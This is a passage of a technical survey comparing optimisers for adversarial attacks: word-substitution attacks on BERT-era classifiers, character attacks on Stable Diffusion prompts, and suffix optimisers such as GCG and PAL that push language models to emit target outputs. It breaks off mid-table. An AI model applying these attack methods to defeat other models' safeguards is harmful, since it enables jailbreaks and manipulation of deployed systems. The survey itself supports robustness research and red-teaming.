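| Film reviews, LSTM | 2.6% | 0.9% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| News topics, CNN | 24.1% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| News topics, LSTM | 43.8% | 40.0% | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Yahoo questions, CNN | 13.7% | 8.9% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
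| Yahoo questions, LSTM | 15.8% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 7.9% |

In one review, the 2018 algorithm replaced three words, including "director", which became "superintendent". The improved version needed only one change, from "a unique masterpiece" to "a sole masterpiece".

Part of the improvement may come from a larger search space and more computation. Repeated changes can replace a synonym with its own synonym, moving a word farther from the original than a single change allows. The population also grows with the length of the text, so a 230-word review gives about 230 starting texts, nearly four times the 60 that Alzantot and colleagues used. The tables of Wang and colleagues give no query counts. They also tested a third classifier, but its accuracies on news topics are identical to the CNN's, which looks like a copying error.

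### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of texts, but each text moves towards good texts instead of having children. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted it to word substitution. The search remembers the best version of each text so far and the best text in the whole swarm. Each text has a velocity for every word, which sets the chance of copying the word from one of these best texts:

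$$v_d \leftarrow \omega\, v_d + (1-\omega)\big[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\big]$$

$x_d$ is the current word at position $d$, $p_d$ is the word there in the text's own best version, and $g_d$ is the word there in the swarm's best text. The inertia weight $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so earlier velocities count for less over time. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-v_d})$ turns the velocity $v_d$ into a probability.

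Texts move towards the best ones only if $I$ is 1 when the two words differ and −1 when they match, but Zang and colleagues print the opposite signs. With a velocity of 0 and an inertia weight of 0.8, a word that differs from the corresponding word in both best texts should have a 60% chance of changing, but with the printed signs it has a 40% chance.

Early in the search, texts move mostly towards their own best versions, and later towards the swarm's best. Each text may then mutate, with a probability that falls from 80% when a tenth of its words differ from the original to zero when half do. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues does not reduce mutation as edits accumulate.

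Zang and colleagues report that the swarm outperformed genetic search at every population size and iteration limit they tried. But an iteration of the swarm can take many more queries than one of genetic search. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, mutation scores every substitute for every word before drawing one, which could take up to 240,000 queries on the film review. Two rows in the table of success rates are also identical in all six figures, although they are for different combinations of search method and substitutes, so the table needs to be read with care.

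### Greedy search first, then a genetic algorithm

Genetic search wastes much of its effort on words that have little influence on the label. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, therefore start with a greedy search and use a genetic algorithm only to shrink the edit. Their method, TAMPERS, works as follows:

1. Score every substitute for every word once, and rank the words by their largest gain.
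2. Replace words in that order until the label changes.
3. Restore the least important of the replaced words.
4. Run a genetic search over substitutes for the words that are still replaced.
5. If it finds a text with the wrong label, return to step 3. Otherwise, keep the last text that worked.

The genetic search keeps a population of 10 texts and runs for up to 100 generations. It copies the best 20% of texts into the next generation and draws parents from the best half. Zhao and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on four sets of reviews.

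| Reviews | Average length in words | Success rate | Words changed | Lowest share changed by a greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 225 | 99.6% | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| Yelp | 129 | 95.9% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| MR films | 19 | 93.4% | 9.6% | 14.5% |
| SST-2 films | 17 | 93.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% |

On the IMDB reviews, this means changing about five words instead of 11 or 12. TAMPERS took 98 seconds per review, compared with 1,495 for the particle swarm and 2,477 for the 2018 genetic attack. Alzantot and colleagues had reported 43.5 seconds for their successful attacks, but they attacked a small recurrent network and limited reviews to 100 words.

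The comparison with greedy attacks does not show how much the genetic stage contributes. Any greedy attack could try undoing its edits one by one, using one query for each, but Zhao and colleagues did not add this step to the other attacks. TAMPERS also combines substitutes from two sources, WordNet and the HowNet database, and considers up to 50 for each word.

Restoring words in a fixed order can miss a smaller edit. In the 20-word review, step 1 ranks "perfect" first, "moving" second and "music" third. Suppose the label first changes when all three are replaced. TAMPERS then restores "music" and searches over the other two words, which reach only 40% together, so it stops at three edits, even though changing "perfect" and "music" would have been enough. Restoring each of the three words separately would find this pair.

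The genetic algorithm is also unnecessary when few words remain. Two words with 10 substitutes each give only 100 combinations, while a population of 10 running for 100 generations can take up to about 1,000 queries. Zhao and colleagues list the high number of queries as a weakness, which arises because the genetic search restarts after every restored word.

A related method works when the model returns only a label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) first replaces words in up to 30% of positions with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original. It runs a genetic algorithm only after these two steps.

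### Evolutionary searches on classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, use genetic search to look for the fewest edits that change a classifier's explanation without changing its label. The explanation, produced by the tool LIME, is a list of the words that mattered most. In one text about dogs, changing "play" to "toy" lowered the similarity between the old and new lists to 28.9%. Changing four words in the same text lowered it to 26.5%. A search that stopped at the four-word edit would make the explanation look more stable than it is.

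*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, an algorithm that stores each candidate as a list of changes instead of a full text. It builds every starting candidate with five mutations, and crossover includes each parent's changes with a probability of 50%. To find substitutes, it hides the chosen word and looks for words whose embeddings fit the four words on either side. It then keeps the substitute that does most to change the label, as Perturb does.

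On short film reviews, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while the greedy attack BAE reduced it to 36.5%. GAversary changed 20.7% of the words and used an average of 133 queries, while BAE changed 13.7% and used 63. GAversary does not constrain parts of speech or similarity of meaning, so the lower accuracy may reflect looser rules as much as a better search.

The settings behind these figures are uncertain. In the text of their paper, Singh and colleagues give a population of 60 and report that the search stopped improving after 20 generations, but their table of settings lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations. Even 20 candidates with five mutations each need 100 mutations before the first generation, and each mutation tests several substitutes. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 92 queries they report for one classifier. The method is also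 supposed to skip common words such as "the", but the published examples include a change from "the" to "per".

*OASIS* (2026) uses evolution to choose which attacks to run and in what order, rather than to choose individual edits. Each member of its population is a chain of existing attacks on text classifiers. With 10 attacks to choose from, there are 720 possible chains of three, and testing each one means running its attacks on many texts. *OASIS* therefore scores chains on 100 texts with a local model, then reuses the selected chain on other models and datasets.

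Each chain has two scores, its success rate and how much it changes the texts. The algorithm, NSGA-II, looks for chains that no other chain beats on both, and a separate rule picks one compromise from the final set. A chain may not repeat an attack, which rules out ordinary crossover, since crossing A-B-C and C-A-D position by position could give A-A-C. *OASIS* instead uses a crossover that preserves the order of the attacks and avoids most repetitions, and it treats any chain that still repeats an attack as invalid.

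## Results on short prompts and text classifiers

In 2023, Zhuang and colleagues used all three kinds of search to attack Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates images from text prompts. It reads each prompt with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that maps texts and images into a shared embedding space. Each search could add five characters to a prompt, and the goal was to lower the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the edited and original prompts. The searches ran only the text encoder, which takes far less computation than generating an image.

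### Five characters added to a prompt

PGD ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Genetic search ran for 50 generations of 20 candidates, with a mutation rate of 0.3. Greedy search took the top five characters. As a baseline, Zhuang and colleagues added five random characters.

They then generated images from the edited prompts and computed a CLIP score, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and a text. A lower score means a poorer match and so a stronger attack. In the untargeted attack they tried to change the image in any way, and in the targeted attack they tried to remove one chosen object and leave the rest alone.

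| Search | Untargeted score | Drop | Targeted score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.277 | | 0.229 | |
| Random characters | 0.271 | 0.006 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Greedy | 0.255 | 0.022 | 0.204 | 0.025 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.051 | 0.189 | 0.040 |
| Genetic | 0.203 | 0.074 | 0.186 | 0.043 |

Random characters barely changed the score, so most of the effect came from the search. Genetic search did best on both tasks, but PGD nearly matched it on the targeted task.

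### What the ranking rests on

The experiment used only 20 prompts, and the scores had standard deviations of about 0.04. If these are deviations across prompts, the standard error is about 0.009 for each average and about 0.013 for the difference between two averages. The untargeted gap between genetic and greedy search is four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between genetic search and PGD is 1.8 standard errors on the untargeted task and only 0.25 on the targeted one. Because all the searches edited the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would measure these gaps more precisely.

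The searches also had very different budgets. Genetic search evaluated about 1,000 texts (50 × 20). PGD computed 100 gradients, which take about as much compute as 300 forward passes. If greedy search scored each of the 95 printable characters once and joined the best five, it needed only 95 queries. The searches therefore rank in the same order by results as by budget.

Scoring each character once is also a weak form of greedy search, because it ignores how characters combine. CLIP's encoder splits text into tokens, so neighbouring characters can merge. The letters "c", "a" and "t" each have some effect alone, but together they can form a single token with a different effect. A search that fills the five positions one after another accounts for this and needs 475 queries.

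With an equal budget of 1,000 forward passes, greedy search could fill all five positions and then improve each one, using 950 queries in total. PGD could take about 330 steps or restart twice from new weights. These changes would make the comparison of the optimisers much fairer and add little computation.

A tester who repeats the experiment should check in the published code whether greedy search scores the characters again after adding each one, and whether the mutation rate of 0.3 applies to each character or to each child. If it applies to each child, 70% of children don't mutate at all.

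The loss that the searches minimised was the similarity between two texts, while the CLIP score compares a text with an image. That image depends on the generator and its random starting noise, so the search with the lowest loss may not have the lowest CLIP score. A tester comparing optimisers should therefore report the loss as well.

### A larger comparison from 2025

Xia and colleagues reported both quantities when they compared their own method, CAHS-Attack, with the greedy, genetic and PGD attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used one short and one long prompt for each of the 1,000 ImageNet object classes, and generated 50 images per class. Each short prompt was "A photo of" followed by the class name, and ChatGPT wrote the long prompts.

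| Search | Text similarity, short | CLIP score, short | Text similarity, long | CLIP score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| PGD | 0.653 | 0.263 | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| Genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| Auto-Attack | 0.522 | 0.269 | 0.781 | 0.331 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

On short prompts, the original three searches rank in the same order as in 2023 on every measure, but each lowered the CLIP score by less than a third as much as Zhuang and colleagues had found. Although Xia and colleagues describe the gradient-based attacks as upper bounds for the comparison, the query-only genetic search did better than PGD in their results.

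Auto-Attack, another gradient method, lowered the text similarity further than genetic search did, but its images still matched the prompts better than those from genetic search. This is why the loss and the CLIP score need to be reported separately.

On long prompts, the original three searches lowered the text similarity by about a fifth, but the CLIP score hardly changed, and under PGD it rose. A long prompt repeats and elaborates its subject, so the generator may still have enough information to draw it. CLIP's 77-token limit may also matter, because if a prompt already fills that space, the encoder cuts off anything added to the end. A tester should check that the added characters reach the model.

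CAHS-Attack's large lead comes mainly from its evolutionary search, which changes three characters inside the prompt before the tree search adds three more. In one example, the evolutionary search changes "bicycle" to "bic)cle". Xia and colleagues also ran the stages separately and in reverse order on short prompts.

| Version | Characters it changes or adds | Text similarity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
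| Tree search only | 3 at the end | 0.622 | 0.259 |
| Evolutionary search only | 3 inside the prompt | 0.234 | 0.163 |
| Tree search inside, evolutionary search at the end | 3 and 3 | 0.269 | 0.181 |
| Full CAHS-Attack | 3 and 3 | 0.185 | 0.149 |

Every version that edits inside the prompt has a text similarity below 0.27. The tree search that only adds characters has a similarity of 0.622, about the same as the earlier genetic attack. Both optimisers therefore do well when they can edit the words of the prompt.

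CAHS-Attack limits the number of changed characters but does not require the class name to stay readable, so some of its successes may not be adversarial edits. In a prompt such as "A photo of hen", three changes can replace every letter of "hen", the only word that specifies the subject. If the edited prompt no longer names a hen, drawing something else is not a mistake by the generator.

### Word substitutions in a fixed search space

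Yoo and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of greedy and genetic search on classifiers in 2020. They gave every search method the same substitutes and constraints and set no limit on queries to the model. They attacked 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 short film reviews and 1,000 sentence pairs, using substitutes from an embedding table, WordNet or HowNet. Their results cover 15 scenarios, nine against BERT and six against a recurrent network.

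The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack for three of the scenarios with BERT.

| Search | Yelp, embedding table | Queries | Film reviews, embedding table | Queries | Film reviews, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy, re-scoring after each edit | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 | 78.6% | 214 |
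| Beam search with *b* = 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

On the Yelp reviews, more thorough searches need more queries for each point gained. Re-scoring adds 5.8 points over importance ranking for about 620 more queries. A beam of eight adds 3.2 points over re-scoring for about 4,700 more, and the particle swarm adds another 4.5 points for about 14,700 more. Genetic search uses nearly as many queries as the beam but finds fewer edits than re-scoring.

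In the middle scenario, beam search, genetic search and swarm search all succeed on 21.8% of texts. Methods this different would be unlikely to reach the same figure if many other texts had a working edit to find, so the limit probably comes from the strict search space. With HowNet's substitutes, success rates on the same classifier and reviews are about 80%.

Genetic search has a higher success rate than beam search with a width of eight in only one of the 15 scenarios, by 0.4 points, and ties with it in two. It uses more queries than beam search in 11 scenarios. Yoo and colleagues therefore conclude that genetic search is generally the worse choice.

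Genetic search, however, has a higher success rate than plain re-scoring in 10 of the 15 scenarios, including all nine with short texts. Its lead on short texts ranges from 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points, but it uses 5 to 15 times as many queries. A narrow beam can achieve much of the same gain with fewer queries. The lead is largest for film reviews with WordNet substitutes, where re-scoring succeeds on 59.4% of texts with 69 queries and genetic search on 65.6% with 1,063. A beam of four reaches 64.6% with 170.

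The particle swarm's advantage also depends on text length. Yoo and colleagues report that its success rate averages 1.2 points higher than the beam's and that it uses 6.3 times as many queries, leaving out one extreme case. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the long Yelp reviews, where it averages 2.8 points. On the short texts it averages 0.1 points, so the extra queries barely raise the success rate.

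Yoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with limits on the number of queries. On both kinds of review, importance ranking finds many edits under a low limit, but re-scoring and beam search overtake it as the limit rises. The genetic search and the swarm lag behind. The sentence pairs are an exception, because importance ranking first has to delete each word in turn, which uses queries that other searches can use to try edits.

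The choice of search also affects the size of the edits, which success rates don't measure. On Yelp reviews that every search attacked successfully, with embedding-table substitutes, re-scoring changed 3.4% of the words, a beam of eight changed 3.2%, and importance ranking by deletion changed 6.9%. Perplexity rose by 47% after ranking and by about 20% after the beam search, so ranking was faster but produced less natural text. A strict limit on changed words would therefore put ranking at a greater disadvantage than the success rates show.

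They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and importance ranking for longer texts or when time is short. If computation does not matter, they favour beam search or the particle swarm for long texts.

### TextGrad against greedy search

In 2022, Hou and colleagues tested PGD, which Yoo and colleagues had not, by comparing TextGrad with several other attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Lower perplexity means more fluent text.

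| Attack | Search | Success rate | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy, importance ranking | 82.8% | 431 | 1.03 |
| BERT-Attack | Greedy, importance ranking | 86.4% | 411 | 1.69 |
| BAE-R | Greedy, importance ranking | 86.6% | 287 | 1.15 |
| BBA | Bayesian optimisation | 86.0% | 421 | 9.41 |
| GBDA | Gradients on a distribution over texts | 85.7% | 314 | 11.44 |
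| TextGrad | Projected gradient descent | 93.5% | 266 | 3.65 |

TextGrad succeeds most often and produces the most fluent texts, but it takes two to four times as long as the greedy attacks. GBDA is slower still and succeeds less often, even without a fixed limit on the number of changed words.

These attacks differ in their substitutes as well as their search methods. To compare the search methods more fairly, Hou and colleagues combined importance ranking with TextGrad's candidate lists. This greedy attack succeeded on 87.8% of the film reviews. TextGrad's success rate was 5.7 points higher than this attack's and 10.7 points higher than TextFooler's, so the choice of substitutes and constraints may account for almost half of TextGrad's lead over TextFooler.

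The table gives the success rates with the same candidates on all five tasks and three classifiers. RoBERTa and ALBERT are language models of the same type as BERT.

| Task | BERT: greedy | TextGrad | RoBERTa: greedy | TextGrad | ALBERT: greedy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 87.8% | 93.5% | 91.1% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| MNLI | 88.2% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 95.4% | 88.7% | 94.4% |
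| RTE | 60.7% | 71.9% | 78.8% | 83.9% | 82.5% | 87.4% |
| QNLI | 68.0% | 70.5% | 63.7% | 68.0% | 62.7% | 72.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 60.4% | 74.5% | 62.4% | 75.2% | 73.3% | 85.1% |

TextGrad is ahead in all 15 comparisons, by 2.5 to 14 points. This is good evidence that it finds more edits than importance ranking when both choose from the same candidates. It doesn't show that PGD is better than greedy search in general, because importance ranking is the greedy procedure that needs the least computation. Yoo and colleagues found that re-scoring had a higher success rate than deletion ranking on every set of short texts, by 1.3 to 25 points, so TextGrad's lead over a re-scoring search could be much smaller.

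On short texts, this greedy attack also could not use all 2,000 of its allowed queries. In a 17-word review with 50 candidates per word and a limit of four edits, it ranks words by deleting each one in turn and stops after at most 217 queries (17 + 4 × 50). Re-scoring all candidates for the unedited words after each edit would take up to 3,100 queries, about as much compute as an average TextGrad search, so that version would be a suitable baseline if the cap were higher.

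BBA's results also show that the best attack can change with the task. On news topics with BERT, BBA succeeded on 74.7% of texts and TextGrad on 74.5%, and BBA's texts had half the perplexity. On the other two classifiers, TextGrad's success rate was higher by 9 and 30 points.

### Changing an explanation instead of a label

In 2025, Burger and Walter compared genetic and greedy search on a different goal, changing a classifier's LIME explanation without changing its predicted label. They used Twitter posts averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29. They measured the similarity between the old and new lists of important words in nine ways and set four thresholds for success, giving 72 combinations across the two sets of texts.

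Genetic search had the higher success rate in 40 combinations and greedy search in 14, with 18 ties. Some gaps were large. With one measure at the strictest threshold, genetic search had a success rate of 45% on the symptom descriptions, compared with 9% for greedy search. With another measure at the second-strictest threshold, greedy search led on the same texts, 65% to 50%.

Genetic search sometimes needed to change far fewer words as well. By one measure, the smallest successful edit to a symptom description changed three words with genetic search and seven with greedy search. On the Twitter posts, the two methods' smallest edits were usually the same size, and greedy search found a smaller one in a few cases.

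Both methods produced edits of varying quality. In a description of a rash on the "back, elbows, and knees", greedy search replaced "knees" with "hips", which changes the symptoms, while genetic search replaced "covered" with "encompassed", which keeps the meaning. In a post about a word game, greedy search produced the better edit, replacing "good job" with "nice job", while genetic search replaced "hit" with "strike".

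Greedy search was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it ranked words by how much deleting each one changed the classifier's output probability, while the goal was to change the explanation. A word with little effect on the label may still have a large effect on the explanation. Ranking words by their effect on the explanation would fit the goal better but take longer, because LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text to produce a single explanation.

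Genetic search also took about 250% more time per text than greedy search, even with a population of 10 and only 10 generations. Burger and Walter did not give greedy search extra time to restart or keep several texts in a beam. The comparison therefore supports using genetic search instead of this greedy search, if the time is available.

Burger and Walter say they selected only 20 texts from each set, so every success rate should be a multiple of 5%. But nearly all of genetic search's rates on the Twitter posts are multiples of 1/17, such as 6%, 12% and 24%, and most of greedy search's rates on the symptom descriptions are multiples of 1/23. The two searches may therefore have run on different numbers of texts. With samples this small, a gap such as 82% to 80% is not evidence that either search is better.

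### Why genetic search wins some comparisons and loses others

Much of the disagreement disappears when weaker and stronger greedy searches are considered separately. The table shows which methods genetic search was compared with and how much more computation it used than they did.

| Comparison | Greedy search | Work done by genetic search | Higher success or stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, five characters | Top five characters | About 10 times as many queries, if greedy scored each character once | Genetic |
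| Burger and Walter, explanations | Ranking by effect on the label | About 3.5 times as much time | Genetic in 40 of 72 combinations, greedy in 14 |
| Yoo and colleagues, short texts | Re-scoring | 5 to 15 times as many queries | Genetic in all 9 scenarios |
| Yoo and colleagues, short texts | Beam of eight | 2 to 5 times as many queries | Beam in 6 of 9, genetic in 1 |
| Yoo and colleagues, Yelp reviews | Re-scoring | 3 to 8 times as many queries | Greedy in 5 of 6 scenarios |

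Genetic search has its largest lead over greedy searches that score edits only once or rank words for the wrong goal. The lead is smaller over greedy search that re-scores edits, and it almost disappears against beam search with a beam width of eight. On short texts, part of genetic search's advantage over plain greedy search therefore seems to come from keeping more than one candidate, which beam search does with fewer queries.

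Results differ on Yelp reviews because they are longer. Genetic search starts by changing one random word in each of 60 texts. If every word is equally likely to be picked, these changes cover about 96% of the words in a 19-word film review but only about 37% of those in a 129-word Yelp review. Re-scoring tries every word before it makes its first edit. It also continues until the label changes or no edits remain, whereas genetic search stops after 20 generations. A larger population and more generations might help on long texts but would require even more queries.

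Genetic search may also work better with free characters than with synonyms. An added character can change how its neighbours form tokens, so the best five characters together may not be the best five separately. Synonyms stay in their own positions and often have similar meanings, so their effects should be closer to independent. Yoo and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since re-scoring comes within 7 points of beam search of width eight in every scenario. But no experiment here varies only the type of edit, so the explanation is a guess.

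PGD's rank is less certain. It outperformed a weak greedy search on prompts and importance ranking on classifiers, but did worse than genetic search on short prompts. Hou and colleagues did not include a genetic search or re-scoring in their comparison. A complete test on classifiers would give TextGrad, beam search and genetic search the same candidate lists and amount of computation.

In 2025, Xia and colleagues found the same order of the three searches on short prompts, but the effect on images nearly disappeared on long ones. The figures from 2020 and 2022 describe BERT and similar classifiers of that period, and the newer studies do not retest them. Burger and Walter had a different goal, and the 2026 comparison of GAversary with the greedy attack BAE used different constraints for each attack. Yoo and colleagues published their code, which is built on TextAttack, so a tester could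 repeat their comparison on a newer classifier without rewriting the searches.

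## Results on language models at equal compute

Most comparisons on classifiers let some search methods use far more compute than others. Two 2026 studies on language models gave every optimiser the same number of FLOPs. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a benchmark with TROPT, and *Claudini* used an AI agent to design new optimisers.

### Comparing by steps or by FLOPs

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares GCG with a baseline called RandomToken, which replaces all ten tokens of a suffix with random ones at every iteration. RandomToken gets many more iterations because each takes much less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses the same baseline, with 500 iterations for RandomToken and 10 for GCG. RandomToken runs the model once per iteration, so it uses 500 forward passes. With 128 candidates per step, GCG's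 ten steps take as much compute as about 1,310 forward passes, or about 2.6 times as much as RandomToken.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two methods that do not search over tokens. One uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt, and the other tries ready-made wordings. On the base version of Tulu 3 8B, all three succeeded on every prompt within ten steps, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much compute as the ready-made wordings to reach a 50% success rate.

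That ratio depends on whether the total includes the judge, the model that decides whether an attack has worked. Ehghaghi and colleagues include an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads about 2,000 tokens at every step, which takes about 32 trillion FLOPs by their formula. One GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model then takes about seven times as much compute as trying one ready-made wording, compared with more than 50 times as much without the judge. A search that minimises a loss does not need a judge at every step, so a tester should report the judge's compute separately.

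GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. The formula gives about five times as much compute per step for the larger model, including the judge. The rest of the increase comes from needing about four times as many steps.

These runs of ten steps with 128 candidates used about 0.5% of the compute of a usual GCG run, so they measure early progress rather than what a full search could reach. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report an "average efficiency" in units of success per FLOP, but their printed definition divides the area under the success curve by the total compute, which gives an average success rate. The compute needed to reach a fixed success rate is easier to interpret.

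### Fourteen optimisers with the same budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested 14 optimisers on four open models: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Each optimiser searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the model produce a fixed target output. They ran each optimiser 45 times per model, using 15 prompts with three random starting suffixes each. A run stopped at 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly the compute of one full GCG run, unless the method finished earlier by design.

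The table shows how many steps each method could take with the compute of 500 GCG steps. It counts a gradient as three forward passes and leaves out small extras such as GBDA's final draws.

| Optimiser | Work in one step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 1 gradient | 86,000 |
| PEZ | 1 gradient | 86,000 |
| GBDA | 10 gradients | 8,600 |
| RAL | 32 candidates | 8,000 |
| Random Search | 128 candidates | 2,000 |
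| PAL | 1 gradient, 128 candidates | 2,000 |
| MAC | 1 gradient, 256 candidates | 990 |
| GCG | 1 gradient, 512 candidates | 500 |
| AutoPrompt | 1 gradient, 512 candidates | 500 |
| ARCA | 32 gradients, 512 candidates | 420 |
| QCG | 1,024 candidates | 250 |
| GASLITE | 10 gradients, 1,792 candidates | 140 |
| BEAST | 225 candidates | Stops after 20 |
| AdvDecoding | 960 candidates | Stops after 20 |

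ARCA and GASLITE both average gradients before shortlisting tokens, and GASLITE then changes up to seven tokens per step. Random Search replaces a block of neighbouring tokens with random ones and shortens the block as the search goes on. BEAST and AdvDecoding are beam searches that build the suffix one token at a time, using tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. They stop when the suffix is complete, having used less than a tenth of the compute budget.

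### Mean rank and the critical difference

Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the 14 optimisers on each run by the lowest loss each reached, with 1 as the best, and then averaged the ranks. Averaging the raw losses would have given the most weight to prompts with large losses. If all 14 optimisers were equally good, each would have a mean rank of about 7.5. A mean rank does not show how far apart two methods are. For example, losses of 0.10, 0.11 and 3.00 give ranks of 1, 2 and 3, although the first two are almost the same.

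To separate real differences from chance, they used the Nemenyi test. For $K$ optimisers and $N$ runs per optimiser, two mean ranks differ significantly if the gap between them is larger than the critical difference

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\,\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6N}}$$

The constant $q$ is about 3.35 for 14 optimisers at the 5% significance level. Each optimiser has 180 runs across the four models, so the critical difference is 1.48.

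The formula treats the 180 runs as independent, but the three runs for each prompt-model pair differ only in their random seed. If each pair counted once, $N$ would be 60 and the critical difference would rise to about 2.6. The smaller significant gaps in this benchmark are therefore less certain than they appear from the test.

### Which optimisers reached the lowest loss

PAL had the best mean rank, about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5, GCG at about 4.5, and RAL, which uses no gradients, at about 5. GBDA, PEZ and the two beam searches ranked below these four, and HotFlip was significantly worse than every other method.

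PAL's lead over GCG barely exceeds the critical difference, and MAC's lead is below it. MAC also used 256 candidates per step and GCG used 512, so MAC took twice as many steps with the same compute. Some of its advantage may come from those extra steps rather than from its averaged gradient.

With the same compute, HotFlip and PEZ could take over 170 times as many steps as GCG, but they still ended with higher losses because they chose their edits badly. HotFlip can use its whole compute budget moving between the same few texts, as in the "cup" and "lamp" example.

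Ben-Tov and Sharif also combined PAL's 128 candidates with MAC's averaged gradient to make McPAL. Its mean rank was 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. The ranks of PAL and MAC are higher than before because the list now has 15 methods. The differences between the three are well below the critical difference of 1.60, so the benchmark does not show that McPAL is better than PAL.

The study used BLEU to measure how closely the models' outputs matched the targets, to check whether the models actually wrote them. Optimisers with better mean ranks also tended to have higher BLEU scores, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

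### Smaller budgets

Ben-Tov and Sharif recomputed the ranking from the best suffix each run had found at three earlier points.

| Budget in FLOPs | GCG steps, if the full budget allows 500 | Rank correlation with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 167 | 0.98 |
| 3 × 10^16 | 50 | 0.91 |
| 10^16 | 17 | 0.58 |

PAL was first and HotFlip last at every budget, and MAC stayed in the top three. The order below the top three changed much more at the smallest budget. GCG changes one token per step, so in 17 steps it cannot replace all 20 tokens of a random suffix. The beam searches rank higher at small budgets because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving, but even at those budgets they remain behind PAL, RAL and MAC.

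A tester who can run only a few GCG steps per prompt cannot rely on a ranking from full-length runs. Cutting the full budget to a third, however, barely changes the ranking.

### The same optimisers on embedding models

A second benchmark used models that return an embedding. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a 30-token suffix to a passage and tried to bring its embedding closer to the average embedding of a set of search queries. They ran the same 14 optimisers on four models, with eight topics and three seeds for each. The budget on each model was enough for about 350 GCG steps.

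The optimisers ranked in almost the same order as on language models, with a rank correlation of 0.94. PAL had a mean rank of 2.31, MAC 2.48 and GCG 3.14. With only 96 runs per optimiser, the critical difference is 2.03, so PAL's lead over GCG is not significant here.

When McPAL was added to the comparison, it again had the best mean rank, at 2.27, and PAL's mean rank worsened from 2.31 to 2.94. PAL's rank worsens by one on each run where McPAL beats it, so if the existing runs stayed the same, McPAL had a lower loss than PAL on about 63% of runs. This advantage is modest, and the test found no significant difference between the two methods.

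### What the benchmark leaves out

The 14 optimisers do not include a genetic algorithm with crossover. QCG comes closest to using a population, since it keeps the 128 best suffixes found so far. At each step it makes 1,024 new candidates by changing one random token in stored suffixes, then runs the model on them. It never mixes two suffixes, so its result doesn't show how well crossover works. Ben-Tov and Sharif also reduced the number of candidates from the original method's 8,192 to save compute.

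The version of PGD by Geisler and colleagues, which uses a simplex projection and an entropy limit, is also missing. GBDA and PEZ represent continuous relaxation, but their poor results do not show how well this version would perform.

The comparison is also limited by its settings. The optimisers mostly kept the values from their original papers, and the embedding benchmark reused them. GBDA, for example, ran without lowering its temperature or learning rate during the search, and a schedule for either might have improved its results. Ben-Tov and Sharif list tuning for each model and task as future work.

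### PGD, GCG and a genetic algorithm in *Claudini*

*Claudini* compares all three families at equal compute. Its 33 baselines include GCG and many of its variants, the PGD of Geisler and colleagues, and a genetic algorithm by Lapid, Langberg and Sipper. Each method had to find a 15-token input that made a model produce ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning that a method could exploit, so the task measures how well each method lowers a loss.

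The compute budget was 10^17 FLOPs, a third of the budget in TROPT's benchmark. Because the texts are much shorter, this still allows about 550 GCG steps on a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average loss on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for targets that were not used to design or tune the methods.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
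|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
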